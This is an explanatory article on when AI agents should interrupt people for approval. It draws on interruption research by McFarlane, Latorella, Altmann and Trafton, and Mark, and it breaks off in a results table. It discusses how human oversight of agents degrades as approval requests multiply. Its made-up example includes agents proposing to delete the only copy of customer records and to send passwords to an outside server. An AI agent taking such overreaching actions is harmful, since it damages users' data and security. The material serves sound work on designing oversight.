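# When AI agents should interrupt people for approval, and how many requests a person can review

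## Interruptions and approval requests

An AI agent sends an approval request to ask a person to allow or refuse an action before it happens. The person is usually doing something else, so the request is also an interruption. Psychologists have studied interruptions since the 1920s, and engineers later studied them for cockpits and warships. Their work provides terms for describing requests and a way to reason about their downsides. Each request gives a person the chance to stop a bad action but also uses up some of their attention, so past some point more requests may result in less oversight.

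### What happens when an agent asks

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, define AI agents as systems that combine a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) with ordinary software that can run external tools. A tool might run a command, edit a file, send an email or pay a bill. The model only proposes each step and other software carries it out, so the step can be checked before it happens.

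Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, shows how such a check works. The model names a tool and the input for it, and the software compares this proposal with rules that the user or programmer wrote beforehand. Those rules can permit or forbid the step without interrupting anyone. If no rule does either, the agent stops and the person sees a request. In Anthropic's sample code, the request shows the tool's name, the exact command, a short description if there is one, and a prompt to enter "y" to let the agent continue or "n" to refuse.

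Designers choose which actions an agent's rules allow and which require a request for approval. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes agents that help scientists run large computations. These agents read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They ask before submitting a computation. They also ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because an unseen change there could alter the agent's own permission settings.

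An agent may also stop to ask a clarifying question, which requests information it lacks, such as which database to use for a new project. According to the documentation for Qoder, another coding agent, an approval request needs a decision on whether to allow the operation, while a question needs an actual answer. A standing rule can therefore give an approval in advance, but it cannot answer a question nobody has seen yet. Anthropic sends clarifying questions to the person even where a rule permits the tool.

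Clarifying questions and approval requests also differ in who knows more. When the agent asks a clarifying question, the person has information it needs. When it requests approval, it has usually just been working on the files concerned, and the person has to catch up before judging. A person can approve a request with a reflexive "yes", but that wouldn't answer a question like "which database?". People can still answer clarifying questions without much thought, though, because Anthropic has the model write the answer options along with the question, and a hurried person can always pick the top one.

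### Who receives approval requests

Software developers met these requests early, through coding agents. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, cite industry surveys in which 31% of developers reported using agents in 2025 and 59% in a smaller follow-up in April 2026. They also surveyed 203 developers, of whom 65% wanted an agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. In addition, 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous, which calls for a clarifying question rather than an approval request. The 203 developers were recruited through social media and a paid survey panel, so these percentages describe active users, not the whole profession.

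OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) introduces personal agents for consumers that run all the time, each on its own computer, across whatever apps the user connects. CBS News's *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports that they schedule meetings and make travel arrangements. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (December 2026) also lists email and purchases among their tasks. The user sets rules for what a dot may do alone, and a separate check runs before it acts.

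Products differ widely in how often they request approval. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that four relied on frequent prompts at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode requested approval for every action covered by a permission setting, and they found no way to turn this off. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, gave them no chance to approve or refuse anything.

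### McFarlane's definition and eight dimensions

Daniel McFarlane, a computer scientist then at the US Naval Research Laboratory, wanted a definition of interruption that linguists and psychologists could use as well as interface designers. In *Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction*, McFarlane (1997) defined it as "the process of coordinating abrupt change in people's activities". The process includes everything from the sending of the signal to the person's reaction, so the box on the screen is only one part of an interruption. It requires coordination because someone or something has to decide when and how the person switches. The change must be abrupt rather than gradual, although McFarlane gives no figure for how fast. It can affect what a person thinks, perceives or physically does.

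The definition covers helpful interruptions as well as harmful ones. McFarlane gives the example of a pilot who is so absorbed in fixing a light bulb that they stop watching the altitude, and an interruption could save the aircraft. An approval request at the right moment is also a helpful interruption.

McFarlane also listed eight dimensions along which interruptions vary. Suppose a developer told a coding agent to free disk space, then started reading a colleague's code. The agent proposes deleting the `exports` directory, which it assumes is leftover output.

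| Dimension | The request to delete `exports` |
|---|---|
| Source | A computer: the agent that is doing the clean-up |
| Person | A developer with half a function in memory, who has authority over the directory but may not recall what is in it |
| Method of coordination | Immediate: the developer must answer before doing anything else (the alternatives are negotiated, mediated and scheduled interruption) |
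| Meaning | A call for supervision; other interruptions warn, remind or pass on news |
| Expression | The command, one line of description, and a choice of yes or no |
| Channel | A window on the same screen as the code; it could have been a phone notification |
| Activity changed | Reading code, alone and with full attention |
| Effect | Attention moves from the code to the directory, memory of the function fades, and `exports` goes or stays |

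The taxonomy's practical claim is that the other dimensions cause the effect and that a designer can set some of them. Designers can choose the method, expression and channel. The person and the activity are mostly given, though software can try to pick a better moment. Even the channel can matter. McFarlane and Latorella (2002), in *The Scope and Importance of Human Interruption in Human–Computer Interaction Design*, report that airline pilots made the most errors in their procedures when a spoken interruption arrived during a listening task. Pilots coped best overall when both the task and the interruption were visual.

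### Latorella's stages

The taxonomy describes the interruption but covers little of what happens in the person being interrupted. To study that, Kara Latorella, a human factors engineer at NASA, proposed a stage model and ran an experiment with fourteen airline pilots in a flight simulator (*Investigating Interruptions*, 1999).

In the model, a person first detects the signal, which has to stand out enough to be noticed. The person then interprets it by working out what task it calls for. The next stage is integration, in which the person leaves the main task, either performs the new task or decides when to perform it, and returns to the main task. The person then resumes the main task. Latorella treats this sequence as a simplification because the real mental process is probably more continuous.

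People can leave this path at several points, and Latorella names five resulting behaviours. In *oblivious dismissal* the person never notices the signal. In *unintentional dismissal* the person notices it but does not work out what it calls for. In *intentional dismissal* the person understands it and decides not to act. Any of these three could be dangerous for a pilot who has just received an instruction from air traffic control. They are fairly harmless for an approval request that halts the agent. The agent sits idle, and `exports` is still there because nobody has pressed "y".

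In the other two behaviours, the person responds to the interruption. In *preemptive integration*, they drop the main task and deal with the interruption at once, without considering whether this is a good moment. In *intentional integration*, they think about when to fit it in, and may decide that now is best.

A person can approve the deletion without understanding it, because the same key approves any command. Interpreting the request involves both recognising a permission prompt, which takes a glance, and understanding that this command would remove `exports` and whatever is inside, but only the recognition is needed to answer. In Latorella's model, by contrast, a person who has not interpreted a signal cannot respond to it because they don't know what to do. This is plainly true of a pilot who has to enter a new altitude.

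Understanding can also fail at integration. A developer may read the command correctly and press "y" to get back to the code, without checking whether anything depends on the directory. Another may put off five requests and then approve them in a row. Response speed alone does not reveal either failure, because preemptive integration concerns when a person responds, and a prompt answer can be careful. Two of Latorella's assumptions are also weaker for agents than for aircraft. One is that interruptions are familiar enough to need no complex diagnosis, but an agent may propose an unusual command. The other is that people intend to carry out every task they are given, but a developer may only want the box to disappear.

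In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, so developers who are careful with code do not seem to be much more careful with approval requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 47.7% of survey respondents believed that they read permission requests carefully. Both studies rely on self-reports, and people who skim requests may not know how much they miss.

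### Approval rate and detection rate

*Let the Agent Do It?* cites a 93% approval rate for permission prompts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Oversight depends on the detection rate, which the approval rate doesn't measure. The detection rate is the share of harmful or unwanted actions that a reviewer refuses, out of all such actions that come before the reviewer.

Take 100 requests, five of them harmful, and three reviewers who each refuse seven.

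| Reviewer | Harmful actions refused | Harmless actions refused | Approval rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 93% | 100% |
| B | 3 | 4 | 93% | 60% |
| C | 0 | 7 | 93% | 0% |

The log of answers looks equally good for all three. A lower approval rate would not show how well a reviewer tells harmful actions from useful ones either. A reviewer who refuses half of all requests at random detects, on average, 50% of the harmful actions, but also blocks half of the useful work. The approval rate determines the detection rate only at the extreme, where someone who approves everything detects nothing. Measuring detection requires knowing which actions were harmful, and an ordinary log does not record that.

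The detection rate is also incomplete, because it counts only the actions that reach the person. If a careless rule lets through five of ten harmful actions without asking, a reviewer who catches the other five scores 100%, even though half of the harmful actions went ahead. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) therefore evaluates the whole system. It compares how much overreach (action beyond what the user's task called for) each arrangement blocks. It separately measures how many of the required actions get done, how many prompts appear and how much time the person spends.

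### One developer, three agents, 300 actions

In a made-up example, one developer supervises three coding agents during a six-hour day while doing other work, which is the developer's main task. Together the agents propose 300 actions, three of which are harmful. One would delete `exports`, which turns out to hold the only copy of some customer records, another would send a file of passwords to an outside server, and the third would overwrite the settings of a live system.

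If every action required approval, a request would arrive every 72 seconds on average. A developer who approved them all would answer 297 of 300 requests correctly (99%) but have a detection rate of zero.

McFarlane and Latorella describe a busier stream of alerts, handled by operators of Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard combat system, who had to track which radar contacts were friends and which were foes. In a 1996 exercise, they received an alert every 11.5 seconds on average. About nine in ten alerts took 5 to 10 seconds to review and acknowledge, and the rest called for tasks of 30 to 60 seconds. The average alert therefore took 7.5 to 15 seconds, so alerts required about 65% to 130% of the operator's available time. The developer's requests would come about six times more slowly, but the developer has to fit them around other work, while handling alerts was a central part of the operators'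 job.

Nobody has to turn all 300 actions into requests. Whoever designs the arrangement has these decisions to make:

1. which actions are worth a request at all;
2. whether a request demands an answer at once or waits until the developer takes it up;
3. what a screen, meaning a model or a set of rules that settles some requests itself, may decide without the developer;
4. which work the developer should check at planned points instead of action by action;
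5. how many requests to send one person in a day, given that people look less closely as requests multiply;
6. what to write in each request;
7. how to find out whether the developer is still reading them.

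## McFarlane's four methods and the experiment that compared them

McFarlane's taxonomy lists four ways to deliver a request to a person who is busy with something else: immediate, negotiated, mediated and scheduled interruption. He also ran the first experiment to compare all four on the same task.

### The four methods

McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, explains the methods with the example of an operator who steers an unmanned aircraft while eight software agents search for information that could affect the mission. Each agent sends an alert when it finds something.

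With immediate interruption, the alert appears at once and the operator has to pause steering to deal with it, even in the middle of a difficult manoeuvre. The main drawback is that people often struggle to resume a task where they left off.

With negotiated interruption, the agent announces that it has an alert and the operator decides whether and when to look at it, a choice that immediate interruption removes. McFarlane and Latorella take this idea from ordinary conversation. The psychologist Herbert Clark described four ways people respond to an interruption: they deal with the matter now, agree to deal with it later, refuse, or ignore it.

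With mediated interruption, the agents contact a mediator, such as a program on the operator's pocket computer, which decides when and how they may interrupt. The mediator can also be a person. McFarlane and Latorella give the example of the White House Communications Agency announcer who introduced the president at public events. When aides brought last-minute changes to the guest list, a colleague received the changes and passed them to the announcer in a controlled way. However, someone has to supervise the mediator, which can take more effort than the mediator saves. A mediator could also answer on the person's behalf, which McFarlane and Latorella call interruption by proxy. In 2002 they thought artificial intelligence could do this only for well-defined, predictable tasks.

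With scheduled interruption, the agents may interrupt only at agreed times, for example every 15 minutes, so the operator can plan around them. McFarlane and Latorella cite the case of a university physicist whose students kept interrupting him. After time-management training, he posted a timetable on his door showing when he would accept five-second questions, five-minute problems or full meetings. His time on high-priority work rose from 28 minutes a day to 2 hours 19 minutes.

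### How the experiment worked

McFarlane recruited 36 volunteers, half of them women, with a median age of 21. Most were engineering students. They played a video game in which diplomats jumped from the roof of an overrun embassy, and the player moved a pair of stretcher-bearers left and right to catch them. Each diplomat had to bounce on the stretcher three times, in three different places, and was lost if the player missed once. Players could not pause the game. In each 4.5-minute trial, 59 diplomats jumped, about one every 4.6 seconds. Saving one took 13.7 seconds from the jump to the last bounce, so several were usually in the air at once.

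The interruptions were 80 small matching tasks per trial, one every 3.4 seconds on average. The player saw a coloured shape above two others and had to pick the one that matched it by colour or by shape, as instructed. The task covered the game, which kept running. In pilot tests, people still could not do the matching automatically after two and a half hours of practice.

McFarlane tested six conditions: each of the four methods, the game alone and the matching task alone. Everyone went through all six, so McFarlane could compare each person with themselves. The conditions came in six different orders that formed a Latin square, meaning that each condition appeared once in every position. Each condition also came directly after every other condition exactly once. Three men and three women followed each order. Each participant did 24 trials; the first 12 were practice and the other 12 counted.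 McFarlane told participants that the two tasks mattered equally and gave them no feedback on their scores.

The four methods worked as follows:

- **Immediate:** each matching task appeared as soon as it was due.
- **Negotiated:** a blank matching task flashed up for 150 milliseconds and the game returned. Players pressed one key to bring up the waiting tasks and another to put them away again.
- **Scheduled:** the program held all matching tasks without notice and switched to them every 25 seconds, by which time about seven had built up.
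- **Mediated:** the program estimated the player's workload from the number of figures on the screen and held matching tasks back, also without notice, according to the rule below.

| Figures on the screen | The mediator interrupts when the queue holds |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | any matching task |
| 2 | more than 2 |
| 3 | more than 4 |
| 4 or more | more than 6 |

Players had to finish all waiting matching tasks before returning to the game, except under the negotiated method. The mediator controlled only when interruptions happened and never completed a matching task, so the experiment did not test a filter that settles some requests without the person.

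The mediator's rule also misjudged workload just after an interruption. While players were matching, the figures in the hidden game fell and disappeared, so the players came back to an empty screen. This counted as low workload, and the mediator sent the next few matches straight away. McFarlane did not think this changed the results much, but he suggested measuring how often figures jumped instead of how many the player had kept in the air. Software that treats a pause in typing as a good moment for an approval request could make the same mistake, because the person may have stopped typing to recover from the previous request.

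### What McFarlane found

The method of interruption had a statistically significant effect on all nine of McFarlane's performance measures. He ranked the methods separately for each participant, so that good and bad players counted equally. The rankings show the order of the methods but not the size of the gaps between them. He gave one participant's scores as an example. That person saved 80 of 118 figures without interruptions, 65 with the negotiated method, 46 with each of the immediate and mediated methods, and 39 with the scheduled method.

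The table gives the best and worst methods on the main measures, as McFarlane summarised them.

| Measure | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the game (figures saved) | Negotiated | Scheduled |
| Efficiency in the game (key presses per figure saved) | Negotiated, mediated | Immediate, scheduled |
| Fewest switches between tasks | Scheduled | Immediate |
| Accuracy in matching (number of wrong answers) | Negotiated, mediated, scheduled | Immediate |
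| Efficiency in matching (time from display to answer) | Negotiated, scheduled | Immediate |
| Completeness in matching (tasks left undone) | Immediate, mediated | Negotiated, scheduled |
| Promptness in matching (time from when a task was due to the answer) | Immediate | Negotiated, scheduled |
| Fewest keying errors | Negotiated, scheduled | Immediate |
| Participants' preference | Negotiated, mediated | Immediate, scheduled |

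Methods that share a cell did not differ significantly from each other, which does not show that they are equally good. For example, the mediated method is among the preferred ones, but its preference ranking did not differ significantly from any other method's.

McFarlane concluded that negotiated interruption was the best method overall, but that immediate interruption was best when small delays in starting the interrupting task matter. Negotiation helped because players could choose a gap in the game. Some learned to move the stretcher-bearers to where the next figure would land, do one match, and return in time for the catch. Others let the matches pile up until the game was quiet and then cleared the whole queue, though they could have returned to the game at any point.

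The drawback of negotiation was that matches waited longer and more of them never got done. In *Coordinating the Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction*, an earlier report on the same experiment, McFarlane (1999) found that participants were only procrastinating, not using the delay to give better answers. They gave fewer wrong answers under the negotiated method than under the immediate one, but they also attempted fewer matches. As a share of the matches attempted, errors differed significantly only between the immediate and scheduled methods. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that negotiation protects the main task, but little evidence that it improves people's answers to the interruptions.

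Participants made 9,942 keying errors in the trials that counted. In nearly 23% of these errors, they pressed a key for the game while a matching task was on the screen, most often under the immediate method. These mistakes had no effect because the two tasks used separate keys, but McFarlane warned that they could become serious in systems where both tasks share the same controls. A developer who is typing when an approval request takes over the keyboard could approve the action with a keystroke meant for the code.

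### Preference and self-knowledge

Seventeen of the 36 participants liked the negotiated method best. Seven preferred the mediated method, six the immediate method and five the scheduled method, and one gave no valid ranking. Nine people ranked the negotiated method third or last. McFarlane therefore recommended that an interface meant to please everyone should let people choose how it interrupts them. Participants also tended to prefer the method under which they did better in the game.

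That recommendation is less helpful for approval requests. Preference correlated with the number of figures saved (a rank correlation of 0.24, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none), but hardly at all with the number of matching errors (−0.02). McFarlane suspected that people are naturally biased against tasks that interrupt them, and he paraphrased one participant as saying that "the goal was just to get them out of my face". A developer who can choose how an agent asks for approval will probably choose the method that is best for the code, even if another would catch more harmful actions.

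Before the experiment, participants also rated their own skills, including their computer skills, their ability to handle several tasks and how badly interruptions affected them. Of the 945 correlations McFarlane calculated between these ratings and performance, only two exceeded 0.5. Both linked experience or skill with video games to figures saved under the negotiated method. People who said that interruptions affected them badly did not leave noticeably more matches undone. McFarlane thought the most likely explanation was that people cannot judge their own ability to handle interruptions, though the questionnaire may have been poor or asked about the wrong skills. Participants were better at comparing methods, and their rankings of the methods by how many errors they had made correlated modestly with the actual results.

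People may also misjudge how often something interrupts them. In one pilot test, McFarlane varied the number of matching tasks from 38 to 87 per trial, and the participant did not notice. The test had only one participant, but it suggests that a designer should count approval requests instead of asking users whether there are too many.

The first method participants used seems to have had a lasting effect. Those who started with negotiated interruption saved the most figures across the whole experiment, and those who started with immediate interruption saved the fewest, even though everyone had practised every method for an hour in total. McFarlane suggested that people who felt in control at the start developed better strategies. Each starting group had only six members, so this is weak evidence at best.

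### Other experiments

Drugge, Nilsson and colleagues (2004), in *Methods for Interrupting a Wearable Computer User*, repeated part of the experiment with 20 people and McFarlane's own program. The matching tasks appeared in a see-through display in front of one eye, so people could keep playing while they answered. They tested the scheduled method and two versions of the negotiated method, one that announced tasks with a flash and one that used a bell. They reported the best results for the scheduled method, apart from its long delays. However, its advantages in figures saved and matching errors were not statistically significant, and it had significantly longer delays and more unfinished tasks.

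Under the negotiated methods, participants saved about a third more figures than McFarlane's had and gave roughly half as many wrong answers. Differences in the people or the equipment may explain part of this improvement, because participants also saved about 10% more figures than McFarlane's when they played without interruptions. The rest of the improvement suggests that much of the harm in the original experiment came from hiding the game. An approval request that leaves the main task visible may therefore do less harm than one that covers it, regardless of the interruption method.

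A second experiment from the same research group produced evidence against negotiation. In *Using the "HotWire" to Study Interruptions in Wearable Computing Primary Tasks* (Drugge, Witt and colleagues, 2006), 21 people guided a metal ring along a bent wire, about four metres long, without touching it. They had to walk around a table, kneel and stretch while a head-mounted display showed them matching tasks. Under the negotiated methods, they brought up a waiting task by holding one hand with the thumb up and tapping thumb and finger together in a sensor glove.

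People took 24.8 seconds (26%) longer on the wire with negotiation than with the other methods. They also touched the wire more often than with the scheduled and mediated methods, mainly because they spent longer on it. The number of wrong answers in the matching tasks did not differ significantly between any of the methods. Drugge and colleagues blamed the gesture, which was simple in theory but hard for someone who was bending over a table and had lost their sense of direction. They concluded that designers should first make the interaction easy, and that the choice of method is secondary.

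Unlike McFarlane's game, the wire task can also be paused. A person can stop moving the ring, answer a matching task and continue, whereas figures in the game fall whether or not anyone is watching. Choosing the moment for an interruption is worth less when the main task can wait. The experiment cannot separate this effect from the trouble with the glove, but reading code is more like the wire task than the game in this respect.

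Negotiating an interruption can also be more disruptive than the interruption itself. McFarlane and Latorella describe a 1995 study by Katz of a telephone service that tells people who is calling while they are already on the phone. In one version, the service cut into the conversation for about a second with the new caller's name and number. In the other, it beeped and the user pressed a button to hear the same information. Three times as many participants preferred the automatic version, and they found the one they controlled more disruptive. A two-step approval request, with a notification to open before the question appears, could be similarly annoying if the answer takes only a second. But if someone can properly answer a request in a second, a rule could often have settled it.

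Evidence from an operational system is more favourable to negotiation. Sasangohar, Scott and Donmez (2013) report in *Interruption Management and Recovery in Time-critical Supervisory-level Tasks* that McFarlane and colleagues later applied negotiation to alerts in the Navy's Aegis system. Their software moved less critical alerts to other parts of the display, where operators could open them on demand. According to the review, this could increase the number of critical alerts operators could process. The software also sorted alerts by importance, so any increase may not be due to negotiation alone.

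Sasangohar and colleagues add that waiting for a better moment suits static tasks, such as editing a document, more than fast-changing ones, such as military command, because an interruption in a command centre may contain information the commander needs for the current decision. McFarlane's matching tasks had no bearing on the game, so players lost nothing in the game by postponing them. Many approval requests are similarly unrelated to what the person is doing. For example, knowing that an agent wants to delete `exports` rarely helps a developer understand a colleague's code.

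### How far the results apply to approval requests

McFarlane was cautious about applying his results elsewhere. He wrote in 1999 that they were not enough on their own to support formal design guidelines, and he called the guidelines he published in 2002 tentative. The experiment took place in a laboratory with independent tasks, and he thought interdependent tasks might have produced different results. He left it to future studies to vary the priority and length of the interruptions and how much people had to remember.

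McFarlane also did not test infrequent interruptions. In his experiment a matching task arrived every 3.4 seconds, while the developer with three agents would get a request every 72 seconds even if every action needed approval. He cites a study of office workers who answered the telephone at once when calls were rare but started to negotiate when calls became frequent. A person who gets three approval requests a day may need nothing more than a box on the screen.

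An agent that has requested approval usually stops working until it gets an answer. In the experiment's game, by contrast, an unanswered match just grew older, and the eight agents in the aircraft example would keep searching after sending an alert. If each of the developer's three agents sent 100 requests a day and waited two minutes for each answer, each agent would be idle for 200 minutes a day. With five requests a day and the same delay, each would be idle for only ten minutes. McFarlane's exception for cases where small delays matter could therefore cover many agents that ask often and few that ask rarely.

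Delaying a request is usually safe when the agent stops until it gets an answer, but it does harm when the situation changes in the meantime. An agent may need approval to shut down a server that is leaking customer records, or to buy a ticket before the price goes up. These requests are good candidates for immediate interruption, even if the agent's other requests can wait.

The person's main task often differs from the game too. The game went on while the players were away, and they lost figures. A colleague's code doesn't change while a developer looks at an approval request, though the developer's memory of it fades. The harm that immediate interruption did in the game is therefore most relevant to people whose work continues while they're interrupted, such as someone driving or leading a meeting. For people at a desk, the time and effort of getting back into the work matter more.

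The experiment is least informative about whether people read approval requests. Every matching task had a correct answer, and the instruction, colours and shapes kept changing. A player who always chose the left-hand shape would have been wrong about half the time. The developer who approves all 300 actions is wrong only 1% of the time, and may not find out about the mistakes until much later. The matching tasks forced people to pay attention, so in this respect they are more like clarifying questions than approval requests.

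McFarlane's results therefore apply to people who still read each request. Choosing when to respond protects their main task, while having to respond at once makes them answer faster and make more mistakes. The results cannot show which method best keeps people reading after a hundred harmless requests. Negotiation might help because people could open requests when they have time to think, or it might hurt because they could let requests pile up and clear them all at once, as some of McFarlane's players did with the matches.

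A direct test would mix a few harmful actions into a long series of harmless ones, deliver the approval requests by each of the four methods, and compare detection rates and progress on the main task. It would have to run for days or weeks, since McFarlane's participants spent only about two hours on the tasks and had little time to get used to them. It should also record how long the agents waited for approval, because even a method that helps people catch more harmful actions may fail if they switch it off to get their work done.

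## What an interruption costs the person

An approval request can keep affecting a person after they answer it. Suppose the request to delete `exports` arrives while the developer is working out whether a function can handle an empty file. The developer needs time to read the request and decide, and then more time, called the resumption lag, to get back into the function. They may also resume at the wrong place and miss a bug, feel rushed for the rest of the afternoon, or turn to something else and never finish checking the function.

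These costs do not always rise and fall together. People can work faster and feel worse, or resume promptly and skip a vital step.

### Why it takes time to resume

Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, attribute the difficulty of resuming a task to ordinary forgetting. They argue that goals, which they treat as mental notes of what a person intends to do, fade like other memories, and that the most active goal at a given moment directs what the person does. Earlier theories often assumed that the mind keeps goals in a stack, so that finishing one uncovers the one beneath. Under that assumption, a developer who had answered a request would still have the earlier goal in mind.

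They calculate a goal's activation from how often and how recently the person has used it:

activation = ln(n / √T)

Here n is the number of times the person has brought the goal to mind and T is its age in seconds. In the model, someone concentrating on a goal can retrieve it about ten times a second. If the developer spends two seconds concentrating on "check the empty file", n is 20 and activation is 2.65. A request then takes up the next 20 seconds, and activation falls to 1.45. The goal of judging the deletion, formed with the same effort at the start of those 20 seconds, has an activation of 1.50. The newer goal is slightly more active, so the developer is still thinking about the directory.

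To return to the earlier goal, a person needs a cue they associate with it, such as the line of code where the cursor was. They must have noticed the cue while thinking about the goal before the interruption, and the cue must still be there afterwards. A request that scrolls the editor or covers it with new windows can hide that cue.

The theory also explains why a few seconds' warning should help. The person can use that time to strengthen the goal and link it to something on the screen.

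### How long the lag is, and what a warning does

In *Task Interruption*, Altmann and Trafton (2004) measured the lag with 96 students who planned missions for simulated tanks with limited fuel and ammunition. Ten times in each 20-minute block, the screen switched to a radar task for 30 to 45 seconds. Afterwards, the students took an average of 3.8 seconds to make their first click, compared with 1.9 seconds between clicks without an interruption.

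The extra two seconds understate the disruption, because the measurement stops at the first click. A developer can click in the editor within four seconds and still not remember what they were checking. Longer or more complex interruptions also increase the lag. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) found that people took longer to retrieve a goal after them, and Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, found the same in three experiments. A request that makes the developer search through `exports` therefore takes longer to answer and also makes it harder to resume work on the code.

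Trafton, Altmann and colleagues tested the value of a warning in *Preparing to resume an interrupted task* (2003). They gave the tank task to 17 staff at the US Naval Research Laboratory. Eight saw an alert eight seconds before each interruption, and nine got no notice. Everyone talked aloud as they worked. On average, the warned group showed signs of preparing for 13.5 of their 30 interruptions, and the others for 3.1. Participants mostly prepared by naming their next step ("adjust the munitions") rather than repeating what they had just done.

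The warned group resumed faster in the first 20-minute session. By the second session the difference was no longer statistically significant, because the unwarned group had improved. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a small lasting benefit.

In the 2004 experiments, Altmann and Trafton gave students two to eight seconds' warning and blanked the screen during the warning for half of them. With eight seconds' notice, students who could still see the task resumed it faster than those who couldn't. With two or four seconds, seeing the task made no difference. This fits the idea that people use the time to find cues. However, the gap seems to have appeared because the blank-screen group got slower, and the effect across all four experiments narrowly missed statistical significance.

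The keyboard and mouse did not work during these warnings, so an eight-second warning blocked input for longer than the whole 3.8-second lag. A forced countdown before every approval request would probably waste more time than it saved. With negotiated interruption, the developer can prepare without the freeze by finishing the current line before opening the request.

Some cues also help little. In *Notification, Disruption, and Memory*, Cutrell, Czerwinski and Horvitz (2001) had 16 people search long lists of book titles while instant messages interrupted half of the searches with a sum to solve. Highlighting the person's place in the list helped little or not at all. People often forgot which book they were looking for, and they asked for a reminder more often after an interruption, especially one early in the search. Similarly, an editor that restores the cursor may show developers where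 they were but not what they were looking for.

### The Detroit crash

McFarlane uses an air accident to show what can happen when people do not resume an interrupted task. In 1987, a Northwest Airlines crew in Detroit were partway through their preflight checklist when an air traffic controller called with new taxiing instructions and a warning about possible windshear, a sudden change in the wind. After the call, the crew did not return to the checklist. They took off with the flaps in the wrong position, mistook the resulting emergency for windshear, and crashed a working aircraft.

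A measure of resumption lag would miss this kind of failure, since the crew carried on with the flight. A plausible explanation, based on the memory-for-goals theory, is that the call gave the crew a new goal and taxiing would have kept reminding them of it, while nothing similar reminded them of the checklist. The controller's message was relevant to the flight, so even a worthwhile interruption can do damage. One accident cannot show how often this happens, and McFarlane notes that interruptions do not always cause errors.

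Cutrell and colleagues describe a study of simulated landings in which the best crews used "explicit holds". The crews announced they were suspending the checklist at a particular step, dealt with the interruption, and went back to that step. A developer is in a similar position when replacing a leaked password by hand. If a request arrives after they have created the new password but before they have cancelled the old one, everything will appear to work, and there may be nothing on the screen to remind them of the missing step. Before opening the request, the developer could type a note of the step they have reached, which would serve as an explicit hold.

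### Where the figure of 23 minutes comes from

A popular claim is that people need 23 minutes to recover from an interruption. *Brain-Based Tips For Sharpening Your Focus*, UC Irvine's summary of a Forbes article, attributes the figure to Gloria Mark, who studies digital distraction at the university. It describes the 23 minutes as the time needed "to fully regain focus".

In an interview with Gallup and in the slides of a talk, *The Challenges of Multitasking* (2008), Mark reported on 36 office workers whom her team had shadowed for about three days each. When these people returned to interrupted work on the same day, they did so after 23 minutes and 15 seconds on average, having worked on about two other things in between. This figure measures their time away from the task, most of which may have been useful work, and doesn't show how long they needed to concentrate again after returning.

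*No Task Left Behind?* (Mark, Gonzalez and Harris, 2005) reports similar results for 24 workers at a financial services contractor. On average, they resumed interrupted work after 25 minutes and 26 seconds, with 2.26 other pieces of work in between. The standard deviation was almost 55 minutes, so a few long absences probably account for much of the average.

In the same study, people resumed 77% of interrupted work on the day it was interrupted. They resumed 82% of the work that was their own responsibility, but only 44% of the work where they were helping someone else. They may have resumed some of the rest on a later day, so these numbers may overstate how much work was dropped permanently. A developer who checks a colleague's code as a favour is doing the kind of work that people were least likely to resume that day.

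One of the eight software developers among the 24 workers said that after an interruption about a critical problem elsewhere "you have to shift completely". Another worker described forgetting what they had been testing and running the same test twice. But the developers and analysts interrupted themselves about as often as other people or events interrupted them, and workers in all roles spent only about 11 minutes on a piece of work before switching. Removing every approval request would therefore not give such people an uninterrupted day.

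### Interrupting at a better moment

If how much an interruption disrupts people depends on what they are holding in mind, some moments should be less disruptive than others. In *If Not Now, When?*, Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) first showed 25 people videos of computer tasks and asked them to mark where one step ended and the next began. They predicted that the best moments to interrupt would be the boundaries that most viewers agreed on, such as just after correcting a spelling mistake, and that the worst would be in the middle of a step, such as while typing the correction.

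Sixteen other people then edited documents, summarised video clips and searched the web. An experimenter watched their screens remotely and triggered a full-screen pop-up at a predicted best moment, a predicted worst moment, a random moment or not at all. The pop-up showed the first paragraph of a news story, and the person had to give the story a suitable title.

Annoyance was 56% higher at the worst moments than at the best ones, and people rated the software as more respectful of their work when it interrupted at the best moments. (The paper's introduction calls this a 56% reduction, but the reduction from worst to best is 36%.) Timing had no significant effect on how long the tasks took or on the resumption lag, though the software recorded events only to the nearest second and could have missed small differences.

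The random moments also matter to a designer, because an agent that ignores the person's work will interrupt more or less at random. Annoyance was 43% higher at random moments than at the best ones, but that difference was not statistically significant. Time pressure was the only measure on which the best moments were significantly better than random ones. The worst moments included pop-ups that covered a video while it was playing, which would annoy anyone. The experiment shows that avoiding very bad moments is worthwhile, but it gives weaker support for building software to find ideal ones.

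### Faster work, more stress

Interruptions can make the main task quicker. For *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Mark, Gudith and Klocke asked 48 people, most of them German university students, to play a personnel manager clearing an inbox after a holiday. Each person answered three sets of 12 emails. During two of the sets, someone acting as their supervisor interrupted about every two minutes, by phone or instant message, to ask about personnel matters or something unrelated, such as how many hot dogs to order for the company party.

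| | No interruptions | Related questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Average number of errors | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress (scale of 1 to 20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (scale of 1 to 20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

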